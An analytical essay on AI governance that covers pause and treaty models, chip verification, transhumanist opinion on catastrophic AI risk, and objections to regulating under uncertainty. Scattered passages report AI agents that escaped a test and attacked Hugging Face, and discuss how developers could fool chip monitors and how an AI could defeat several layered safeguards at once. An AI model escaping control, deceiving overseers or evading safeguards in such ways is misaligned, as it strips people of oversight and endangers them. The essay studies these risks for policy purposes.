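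Governments have so far signed a much weaker agreement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed it. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared alerts could be useful, but nothing in the text would make anyone slow down.

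### Whether rivals would stop

The most common objection to all these measures is that China won't stop. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world may get the same dangerous systems slightly later, from developers who are under an authoritarian government and beyond the reach of American law. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a long pause could use it up.

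Part of China's progress depends on America's, however. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and they may steal algorithms or weights. If the American frontier moves more slowly, they have less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that makes progress in two ways. Its own research gains a fixed amount, a, each month, and copying closes a fraction, δ, of the remaining gap, G. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

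T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Copying slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If it provides four-fifths of the follower's progress at first, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months. Halving the rate of copying extends this to almost 15 months, which is a good reason for American laboratories to protect their weights before they slow down. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan infers the share from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time.

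The model's results also partly support the objection. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. A monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the danger from its own AI but raises the global risk to 97%. Requiring researchers to use older AI models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets an unrestrained follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Allocating fixed shares of computing power spreads the delay more evenly. With 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the global risk falls to 41%.

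A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with continued safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 29%. But this assumes the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by defending everyone against its AI. If the follower's programme still runs to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the pause and 99% without it. These figures come from an invented scenario, so the comparisons matter more than the exact percentages. They suggest that the United States has room to slow down for some months but can't make the world safe for long by itself.

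Lifland draws a similar conclusion and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland's group proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei would rather rely on America's lead and on export controls, which limit the chips that China can buy.

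### How long an agreement could last

A treaty would have to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and the country left waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in a race worth 1. Cheating stops being profitable when the chance of detection, p, satisfies

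p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

or p ≥ 32%. Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of finding a secret programme, provided that both governments weigh the odds in this way. A government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, so its rival might reasonably demand better inspections.

The inspections also have to get faster as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing even if nobody uses it to improve AI. A secret programme that started on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. One that started a year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7. Inspectors would have to inspect more intensively to catch a programme in time, until the inspections cost more than the agreement was worth, which happens after 18.9 months in the example.

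| Assumption | Last month in which both countries gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Responding to a violation takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

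Plan A's pause would last 60 months, longer than any of these. Its negotiators would therefore need much cheaper inspections or limits on new chips. Such limits would deal with the cause of the problem, but Gan takes the growth in computing power as given and doesn't model them.

The months depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The model may overstate the problem by treating a country as having lost once a cheating rival overtakes it, since in the main scenario the leader would still reach the final stage first after restarting. The payoffs also make agreement look easier, because they assume a milder risk from racing than the 80% in the simulations. At 80%, a country might prefer to keep waiting even after it caught the other cheating. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly, and the agreement would work only between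 about months 6 and 10.

### Technical and political obstacles

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could prevent governments from restraining AI if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The paper considers an agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train.

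Barnett sorts the ways this could fail by how hard they would be to reverse. Most of the technical failures would be difficult or almost impossible to reverse, while a new government or a serious scare could change several of the political ones.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developers learn to fool the monitors on chips | Chips or chip factories spread too widely to track; developers can train one model across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms become much more efficient; somebody builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |
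| Political | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspections; nobody believes that violators will face consequences | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war | None |

Tracking chips is one of the easier technical problems today. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and a small number of large data centres hold most of the chips' computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes enforcing American export controls by timing a chip's replies to trusted servers to check where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. The paper suggests that such checks could later help to monitor an international agreement. They can reveal a violation, but a government still has to investigate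 and punish it.

Algorithms are harder to contain. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 after five years. At the highest, it would need only one chip within three years. A long pause therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware. Governments could interview the fairly small number of researchers who can advance the frontier, but that would achieve little once AI could do the research itself.

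A dangerous model is also much harder to control once it exists. Training it may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it may take only a few, and the weights of the largest openly available models fit on a one-terabyte disk. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett counts any model that could automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous, because it could help to build a more dangerous one. The difficulty of controlling existing models is a problem for Plan A, which pauses only after AI has reached the level of top human experts, and for Bostrom's advice to pause between building a system and deploying it. By then, inspectors would have to monitor what even small clusters were running.

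The main political obstacle is that an effective agreement needs intrusive inspections, which governments are unlikely to accept today, particularly at military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because missiles are easier to count than copies of a file. Barnett suggests that governments start by exchanging information about their largest data centres and most capable systems. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

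Those steps would cost little compared with a pause, and they would be useful even to a government that never wanted to pause. Barnett urges governments to take them early because nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict how capable a model will be before a company trains it.

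## How seriously transhumanist communities take catastrophic AI risk

Transhumanists were among the first to warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity, even though any law or treaty that slowed AI would also delay what many of them want from it, including an end to ageing. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it was mainly transhumanist thinkers who started and popularised AI safety. Plans to enhance the mind or explore space are pointless if humanity disappears, and people who already take such plans seriously find it easier to take an AI catastrophe seriously.

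The founders of AI safety may not be typical of the transhumanist movement, which has no clear boundary. In a doctoral thesis, Jeffrey (2025) applies the word "transhumanist" to people who take seriously radical life extension, a posthuman future and the development of superhuman AI. This definition includes both those who want to build superintelligence quickly and those who want to ban it. Transhumanist organisations have endorsed the reduction of existential risk for many years, and many leading figures accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the evidence about ordinary members' views is much weaker.

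### Official commitments

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is the movement's best-known statement of principles. The 22 people who first wrote it included Bostrom, Sandberg and Max More, the philosopher who led the extropians, a mostly libertarian group of transhumanists. Others later revised the text, and the board of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, adopted the current version in March 2009.

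The Declaration recognises "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies", and the possibility of losing most or all of what people value. It calls for research and careful deliberation on how to "reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications", which is close to Bostrom's differential technological development. It also describes reducing existential risks as an urgent priority that should be heavily funded.

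Those are strong commitments, but they leave the hardest choices open. The same sentence gives equal urgency to preserving life and health, and Bostrom's later work on timing shows how that goal can conflict with reducing existential risk. The Declaration also calls for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", which both a supporter of treaties and a libertarian who trusts courts and markets could endorse. AI appears only in a passage about the well-being of all sentient beings, as a possible "artificial intellect" that people should treat well. Someone could therefore accept the whole Declaration and still think that AI poses little danger.

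The US Transhumanist Party has been more specific. The platform published by the campaign of its founder, Zoltan Istvan, calls for government policies to protect against existential risk and lists AI as the first example, before plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. The next item in the platform is a smaller and cheaper government. These aims are compatible if protection is cheap, but a new agency to test AI models would add to the government's size and cost. The party's own Core Ideals, on a Transhumanist Party website, include using "science, technology, and rational discourse" to reduce existential risks, but that wording does not mention government.

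### What members have told surveys

Signing an official statement takes little effort, and many people probably join transhumanist groups for reasons other than AI risk, such as an interest in living longer. Four surveys between 2008 and 2017 come closest to showing what members themselves think.

Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, described the World Transhumanist Association's survey of its members. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, summarised a poll funded by Terasem Movement. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) surveyed its audience in 2013 and 2017. About half of those who replied called themselves technoprogressives, meaning transhumanists who want public policy to make new technology safe and share its benefits. IEET's director, James Hughes, discussed the results in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013) and *What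 Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (2017).

| Survey | Replies | Result closest to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, published January 2008 | Reynolds gives no figure | Almost a third expected "abrupt, cataclysmic" social change by 2040 |
| Terasem, July 2012 | 818 | 3.7% predicted human extinction within 100 years |
| IEET, 2013 | More than 400 | 52% of those who supported singularitarianism, and 31% of the rest, expected "cataclysmic" change by 2050; every group wanted more work on global catastrophic risks |
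| IEET, 2017 | Hughes gives no figure | None of the 14 statements typical of technoprogressives concerned an AI catastrophe |

The full statement put to respondents was that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change". It did not mention AI or deaths, and a respondent who expected machines to abolish disease and paid work within a few years could reasonably have agreed with it. Reynolds, a critic of the movement, instead took "cataclysmic" to mean harmful, and concluded that many transhumanists were happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results.

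The 2013 results make Reynolds's reading less likely. Singularitarians expect greater-than-human intelligence to bring an abrupt break in history, and many look forward to it. They agreed with the statement more often than other people did, but barely half agreed. Hughes concluded that it was unclear what they meant by the Singularity, or whether they all thought it would be good.

Some people who feared AI could also have disagreed with the statement. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone by 2050 should have disagreed, because the statement was about what *will* happen. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2060, or a gradual loss of control, should have disagreed too. The share who agreed could therefore be higher or lower than the share who feared AI.

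The Terasem poll asked about extinction, but respondents had to choose a single prediction for the next 50 to 100 years. Accelerating progress followed by a Singularity was chosen by 56.5%, and extinction by 3.7%. The 3.7% includes only people who considered extinction the most likely outcome, since someone who gave it a 30% chance and a Singularity 70% would have chosen the Singularity. The question also covered extinction from any cause, not only AI. The organisers found respondents largely through the social media accounts of well-known transhumanists, and the editor of one website declined to publicise the poll because of concerns about its methods and privacy.

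The best evidence of wider concern is that every group in IEET's 2013 survey wanted the institute to give catastrophic risks a higher priority. This shows what respondents wanted done, but they could say yes without committing to anything, and the risks presumably included pandemics and nuclear war. The survey's question about robots excluded dangerous ones. Among technoprogressives, 81% would grant human rights to robots that think and feel like people, provided they "aren't a threat to human beings".

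The 2017 list is also hard to interpret. Hughes picked the statements that technoprogressives were most likely to agree with, so the absence of one about AI catastrophe could mean that few people agreed with it or that the survey didn't include one. AI appears in the list as a cause of unemployment and as a kind of mind whose well-being matters. The list also includes the statement that people have a better chance of benefiting from technology if they embrace it than if they try to ban it. Agreement with that is some evidence against support for a ban on superintelligence, but it is little evidence of what people think about testing, audits or a temporary pause.

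There seems to be no survey of transhumanists after 2017. London Futurists' *The Rise and Implications of AGI* (2022) describes a survey with 199 replies from 42 countries, but the organisers invited the contacts of three futurist organisations, whether or not they were transhumanists. All the figures in the table therefore date from before ChatGPT, and opinion could have changed considerably since. In a new survey, transhumanists could estimate the probability of catastrophe, as AI researchers have in other surveys, and then say how many years of delay they would accept to halve it.

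### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, four veterans of the movement debated AI online. More, Sandberg, the designer and futurist Natasha Vita-More, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had all been active on the extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Yudkowsky first promoted superintelligence, then worked on making it friendly, and now believes that everyone will die if anyone builds it.

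The organiser, Vita-More's Human+ AI Project, took a side before the event. In its announcement, it called Yudkowsky's position extreme and accused him of treating a possibility as inevitable. The fullest account of the event, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), is by a writer who belongs to what he calls the "hardline pro-AI camp".

Yudkowsky mainly argued that developers cannot inspect how today's language models reach their decisions, so they cannot know what a much more capable version would do. An AI could kill people without hating them, he argued, because it might use their atoms for something else. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would call it a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

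More emphasised the danger of not building advanced AI. Everyone alive is dying of old age, he said, and AI could help to prevent that. Bostrom's timing model tries to make this argument precise. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky's opponents also thought that he demanded perfect safety when several imperfect safeguards would be enough. They called this layering of safeguards the "Swiss cheese" model, because a hole in one slice doesn't matter if the next slice covers it.

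The Swiss cheese model can be very effective. If four safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one action in 10,000 gets through. But an AI that attempted 1,000 such actions would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguards also might not fail independently. Aviation safety relies on similar layers, but hazards such as weather don't adapt to get past them. An AI that understood all four safeguards could look for an action that defeated them together, which would make its chance of success much higher.

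Another reply to Yudkowsky was that language models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which might be transparent and reason like a scientist. His argument about black boxes would then not apply. That would be a good reason to wait for transparent AI, but it doesn't justify making opaque AI more powerful, as companies are doing. Mindplex's writer doubts that transparent AI is possible, and argues that all complex minds, including human ones, are black boxes to some degree. People live with one another despite this, partly because no single person can overpower everyone else.

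Vita-More similarly said that the panelists were good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." They all hoped to live much longer, but they disagreed about whether to build the technology that might make that possible. The debate shows that some transhumanists are concerned about AI, but a panel of four, chosen by one side, can't show how common that concern is.

### How many things would have to go wrong

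More had set out his position in a 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". The position rests on his proactionary principle, which requires people to weigh the downsides of restricting a technology as carefully as the downsides of allowing it. He contrasts this with precautionary regulation, which blocks an innovation until somebody proves it safe and so prevents people from learning by trial and error.

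Part of the essay used the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for AI to destroy humanity. The AI would have to have real intelligence, pursue goals, be able to act in the world, escape control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If all eight conditions are necessary and each has an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of disaster is the product of their probabilities, 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

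David Wood, who runs London Futurists, objected in *The rise of AI* (2023) that this describes only one route to disaster. He pointed out that AI could also cause a catastrophe if someone hacked it or configured it badly, if its design had a flaw, if it met a situation nobody had anticipated, or if it interacted badly with other AI systems. Each extra route makes a disaster more likely. If those five routes were independent and each had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

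The product of eight probabilities is also very sensitive to the estimate for each one. If each condition has a 90% probability, the chance of disaster is 43%, about a hundred times higher than if each has a 50% probability. The conditions are probably not independent, since an AI that can improve itself and deceive people is more likely to escape control. Events since 2023 have made some of the conditions look more probable, and the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face suggests that a dangerous AI doesn't have to be unique.

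More replied to Wood three days later and conceded part of the argument. He said he had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster without doing so. He had meant the list to apply only to the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone. He agreed that Wood's approach made "a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks.

He rejected the suggestion that he wanted AI as quickly as possible. His essay had proposed holding the creators and users of AI accountable through liability, product recalls, contract law and insurance. He expected these measures to slow development compared with doing nothing. He mainly opposed a central "Department of AI". He argued that regulators have their own incentives and often come to serve the industries they oversee, and he cited America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of harmful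 regulation.

More therefore accepts some governance, but much of it takes effect after someone has suffered harm. Liability could work well for an AI that damages a company's accounts, but it is a weak deterrent to harms too large for any company to pay for. Wood distinguishes between local "harm", from which people can learn, and global "ruin", from which they can't, and would allow trial and error only where the risk is local harm.

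Wood has since developed the idea into a list of principles in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (Wood, 2026). He writes that the required evidence of safety should increase with the possible scale of a catastrophe. He also writes that, because a misaligned AI could escape during a test, its developers should provide clear evidence of safety at the design stage, before any test. The attack on Hugging Face that month resulted from such a test. But researchers can't yet establish how a large model will behave by examining its design, so a strict regulator could use this principle to stop all frontier development.

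Wood would limit the regulator too. He thinks any arrangement that concentrates power and would be very hard to reverse should face "an exceptionally high burden of proof", which a permanent world authority over AI might not meet. He also wants to protect everyone who wishes to go on living from involuntary death, but he argues on his blog that scientists could defeat ageing without superintelligence, by extending existing biotechnology and AI. If he is right, More's argument from ageing supports medical research more than it supports a race to superintelligence, though nobody knows whether existing tools would be enough.

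### The optimists

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued with Yudkowsky since 2000, when Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company to persuade its staff to slow down or at least think hard about safety. Goertzel later worked as head of research at Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and left on friendly terms. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel accepts that AI might cause human extinction but objects to concluding that it almost certainly will.

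Yudkowsky's side has argued that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel replies that developers will not choose at random, but will start with some version of human values and give the AI the job of serving at least some humans. This is a fair objection, but a deliberate design can also fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had designed attacked Hugging Face.

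Goertzel also thinks that intelligence and good values tend to go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and show more compassion, and humans can feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than other mammals can. But mammals care for their young and many live in groups, so evolution may have favored compassion in them for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Intelligence has also given humans the means to keep billions of animals in factory farms.

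His preferred safeguard is decentralisation, because an AI that thousands or millions of people help to develop and govern is less likely to serve the narrow goal of one company or army. He compares this with open-source software, which is often safer because many people can inspect it. Decentralisation would reduce the danger of a single bad owner, but it could worsen the unilateralist's curse, because more people would be able to release a dangerous system. Such a release would be harder to correct than a fault in an open-source program, which programmers can repair, because nobody can recall every copy of a powerful model.

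Goertzel considers halting development "next to impossible" and fears that alarm about AI will drive it underground or hand control to a small elite. He was already resisting such control a decade earlier in *Superintelligence* (2015), an article about Bostrom's book of that name, where he discussed Bostrom's suggestion that governments might restrict advanced AI to a few approved researchers. But he also calls it "genuinely dangerous" to proceed without considering who owns an AI, how it works and what it learns from. He worries most about the transition, when AI could destroy jobs faster than poor countries can respond, leading to terrorism and fascist crackdowns.

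Goertzel's disagreement with Yudkowsky may be smaller than it looks. A reader commenting on his essay pointed out that the book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel doesn't expect large language models to become AGI, and is developing a different kind of system because he thinks it would be more capable of moral reflection. So neither man would trust a superintelligent version of today's models. They disagree mainly about whether a better design is achievable and whether there is time to wait for it.

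The sociologist Steve Fuller objects to the whole idea of existential risk. In a 2015 essay for IEET, he called Bostrom's treatment of it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom sees risk only as a threat and not as an opportunity. Fuller prefers the attitude of Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who studied how societies might carry on after a nuclear war. In this view, people who imagine that a disaster has already happened can redesign the world to cope with it, and they may benefit from the changes even if the disaster never comes.

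This is good advice for disasters that leave survivors, but nobody can adapt to extinction. Fuller thinks survivable disasters are much more likely than total annihilation, which may be true of climate change or nuclear war. Fuller also complains that Bostrom distinguishes too sharply between humans and machines. If people gradually merge with AI, a future without *Homo sapiens* could still be a human one. That depends on what the machines preserve, since many transhumanists might be satisfied with a future full of uploaded human minds but not with a planet of paper clips.

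Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, opposes restraint most directly. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a counterpoint to effective altruism, which focuses more on existential risk. Accelerationists generally argue that many competing developers will find and correct mistakes faster than a central planner could, that an authority able to stop AI everywhere would be more dangerous than the AI, and that delay also harms people.

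Competition gives developers little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. The accelerationists' concern about central authority is more persuasive, and Goertzel, More and Wood share it to varying degrees.

Accelerationists also use the word "hyperstition", which the philosopher Nick Land applies to ideas that help to make themselves true. Investors' confidence, for example, can produce the boom they expect. Goertzel uses similar reasoning when he warns that Yudkowsky's pessimism could become self-fulfilling by leaving AI to people who don't care about safety. The same reasoning applies to optimists who call restraint futile, since nobody will try it if enough people believe them. When the Future of Life Institute proposed a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called it an "ultimately futile attempt" to stop progress.

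### Whether they are one movement

Some critics see less difference between these camps than their members do. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group them as "TESCREAL", short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share people, funders and hopes for a technological utopia, and that some of their ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who promise salvation through AI and people who warn of extinction both make the technology seem more important, which helps the companies building it and distracts from present harms, such as biased systems and badly paid workers. Torres and Gebru would rather engineers built limited systems that have a clear purpose and that people can test properly.

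Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames AI's long history of bold predictions partly on vague theory and partly on opportunism. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk, because researchers define such risks by the loss of enormous future value rather than by human extinction. Under that broader definition, a permanent ban on AI can count as an existential catastrophe.

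The movements do share origins. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky came from the extropians' mailing list. But their beliefs differ. A third of the transhumanists in IEET's 2013 survey were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism, and policies within the "bundle" range from bombing data centres to leaving developers alone. The charge of eugenics is also disputed. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, acknowledges that some people call transhumanism a modern, liberal form of eugenics, but says almost all transhumanists firmly defend reproductive freedom.

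The history of an idea also can't settle whether it is true, so a superintelligence could be uncontrollable no matter who first noticed the problem. Even people who reject the critics' account of that history may like their practical advice to build limited systems that engineers can test, since Wood also wants to use such systems against ageing.

### From concern to public policy

Hughes's position shows that people can support governance without thinking the danger is especially high. In his 2013 essay, he argued that a quasi-religious belief in the Singularity leads people to overestimate the chance of a "hard take-off", in which AI becomes superintelligent too quickly for anyone to respond. He expected many smaller social effects to build up over time, and thought democracies could control these more easily.

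He thought existing efforts against cybercrime and cyberwarfare were already laying the groundwork for controlling dangerous AI. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view, since it was a computer break-in and California could sue under an existing law. His expectation of gradual change seems weaker, because a takeoff as short as the one in Gan's race model would leave a parliament little time to respond.

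Hughes also considered what strong governance might involve. He asked whether technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, and noted that similar efforts against other weapons had led to the invasion of Iraq. Off-switches on the internet might help contain a dangerous AI, but they would also help repressive governments control their citizens. He left these questions to his readers, and IEET's surveys don't show how they would have answered.

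Political differences may affect transhumanists' support for AI governance as much as fear of AI does. In the Terasem poll, 33% of respondents were liberals, 27% libertarians, 17% socialists and 16% moderates, and Pellissier described a wide split between supporters and opponents of government. Even among IEET's technoprogressives, who generally favour public policy, only 46% supported world federalism. Two transhumanists could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about a treaty because one trusts governments less.

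The same split appeared when Wood consulted the public before the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety. Transpolitica's *Anticipating AI-30* (2023) published selected comments and was not meant to measure how widely each view was held. One participant wanted an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, while another thought a real agreement was as unlikely as one on climate change. On monitoring, one participant suggested that democracies build a single superintelligence together, because nobody could watch dozens of separate projects. Another observed that people can run AI models in a garage with no internet connection.

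Some less prominent members of the movement also seem to take catastrophic AI risk seriously. One sign is the 2013 request for more work on catastrophic risks. Another is that Goertzel's first conference on beneficial AI, in 2024, included a discussion of how to prevent an AI catastrophe. Wood (2024), in *Notes from BGI24*, recalls it as an intense but good-humoured conversation among about twelve people. Neither shows how many members would accept slower progress to reduce the risk.

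Istvan's recent career shows that even strong concern can produce little political action. He had written optimistically about AI for years, but changed his mind while studying ethics at Oxford. In early 2026, as a Democratic candidate for governor of California, he gave an interview to Liron Shapira, who published it as *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*. Istvan said there was at least a 50% chance of AI killing most people, probably within a decade. He chose 50% because he found it impossible to know which way things would go, so the figure reflects uncertainty more than calculation.

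Istvan still wants useful AI and hopes people will one day merge with it. But he would try to stop superintelligence until people could control it or merge with it fully, and he supports a treaty with China and a "pause button" for AI hardware. His reasoning is transhumanist, since he wants himself and his family to live indefinitely and considers a 50% chance of death too high. He also thinks America must win the AI race against China, and that the egos of world leaders make a treaty unlikely.

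He hardly mentioned any of this to voters. His campaign promised a universal basic income and a robot for every household, and he admitted that his platform did nothing about a danger he thought had about an even chance of killing most of humanity. He said that talking about superintelligence "just loses votes". When his campaign questioned 33 people at a shopping mall in Santa Monica, about seven in ten said their top priority was affording to live and avoiding homelessness.

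## The objection that too little is known to act in advance

Zoltan Istvan put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% because he couldn't tell whether one would happen. Many critics of planned governance think such uncertainty is a reason not to act. Some argue that planners can't know enough to write good rules in advance. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for governments to correct problems as they appear. Still others consider the danger too speculative to rank above harms that AI already causes.

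### What planners can't know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners run economies badly because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. A farmer knows which field floods, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute, but neither could write down everything they know for a ministry. In a market, people can act on what they know and learn from losses which guesses were wrong.

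Even AI developers can fail to predict how their own products will perform. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A regulator would usually know even less than the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law labelling all AI in insurance "high-risk" could put a program that reads scanned forms in the same class as one that decides claims.

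Hayek's argument is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about how companies should build or use AI, but it is a weaker objection to rules that collect scattered knowledge. For example, if California is right about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents, the market did not spread knowledge of them, and a duty to report might have done so.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is a reason to avoid both waiting for proof and legislating on a guess. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can reverse if they turn out to be wrong. For example, a company can end a delay in publishing a model's weights whenever it likes, but nobody can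 recall the weights once they are published.

Waiting for certainty is especially risky when the response is slow. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, while nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. He suggests laws that state general principles and let a regulator adapt the details, as American aviation law does.

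### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Many leading AI scientists signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. The letter said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

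Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the request "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems have caused no significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The attack did little damage, so it doesn't refute their view, but it makes the record of harmless progress they cite look less reassuring.

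A good outcome is also weak evidence that a risk was worth taking. If the six months after the letter had carried a 1% chance of disaster, the world would still have come through safely 99 times out of 100. Amodei makes a better argument against the letter, which is that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. A pause would also have delayed both the danger and the warning that later came from OpenAI's swarm of agents.

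The letter came too early for a useful halt to research, but governments could have used the six months to start building institutions. They didn't need a stronger model to write a rule on reporting incidents or to train inspectors. Very few companies could then match GPT-4, so a common rule would have been easier to agree on than it was by 2026.

### Whether AI will spread slowly enough

Planners need less foresight if a technology changes the world slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were. They accept that it could transform society, but expect this to take decades. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, people must decide to use them, and organisations must change how they work.

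Electricity took a long time to pass through these stages. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how quickly they could learn on real roads.

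The essay says this conclusion holds however fast AI methods improve, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. That may be true of jobs, but it is less convincing for catastrophic risk, since the attack on Hugging Face began before deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

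Events in 2026 have fit the economic forecast better than any hope that AI itself would improve slowly. In September, Narayanan wrote that many companies had basically reached the point where AI writes all their code, but that they still needed engineers and released software only moderately faster. American unemployment was below 5% and growth was average when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their later essay. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens rejects the word "normal" but still thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

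In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan made an exception, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself in a closed loop. In September he argued that even complete automation of research tasks wouldn't close that loop, because people would still do the work between tasks that nobody can specify well. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. Because removing it could break the balance, he called closed-loop self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

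Amodei's proposed speed limit has the same aim. He and Narayanan disagree about how soon AI could transform the world, and Narayanan doubts that self-improvement would necessarily lead to superintelligence, but they identify the same danger point.

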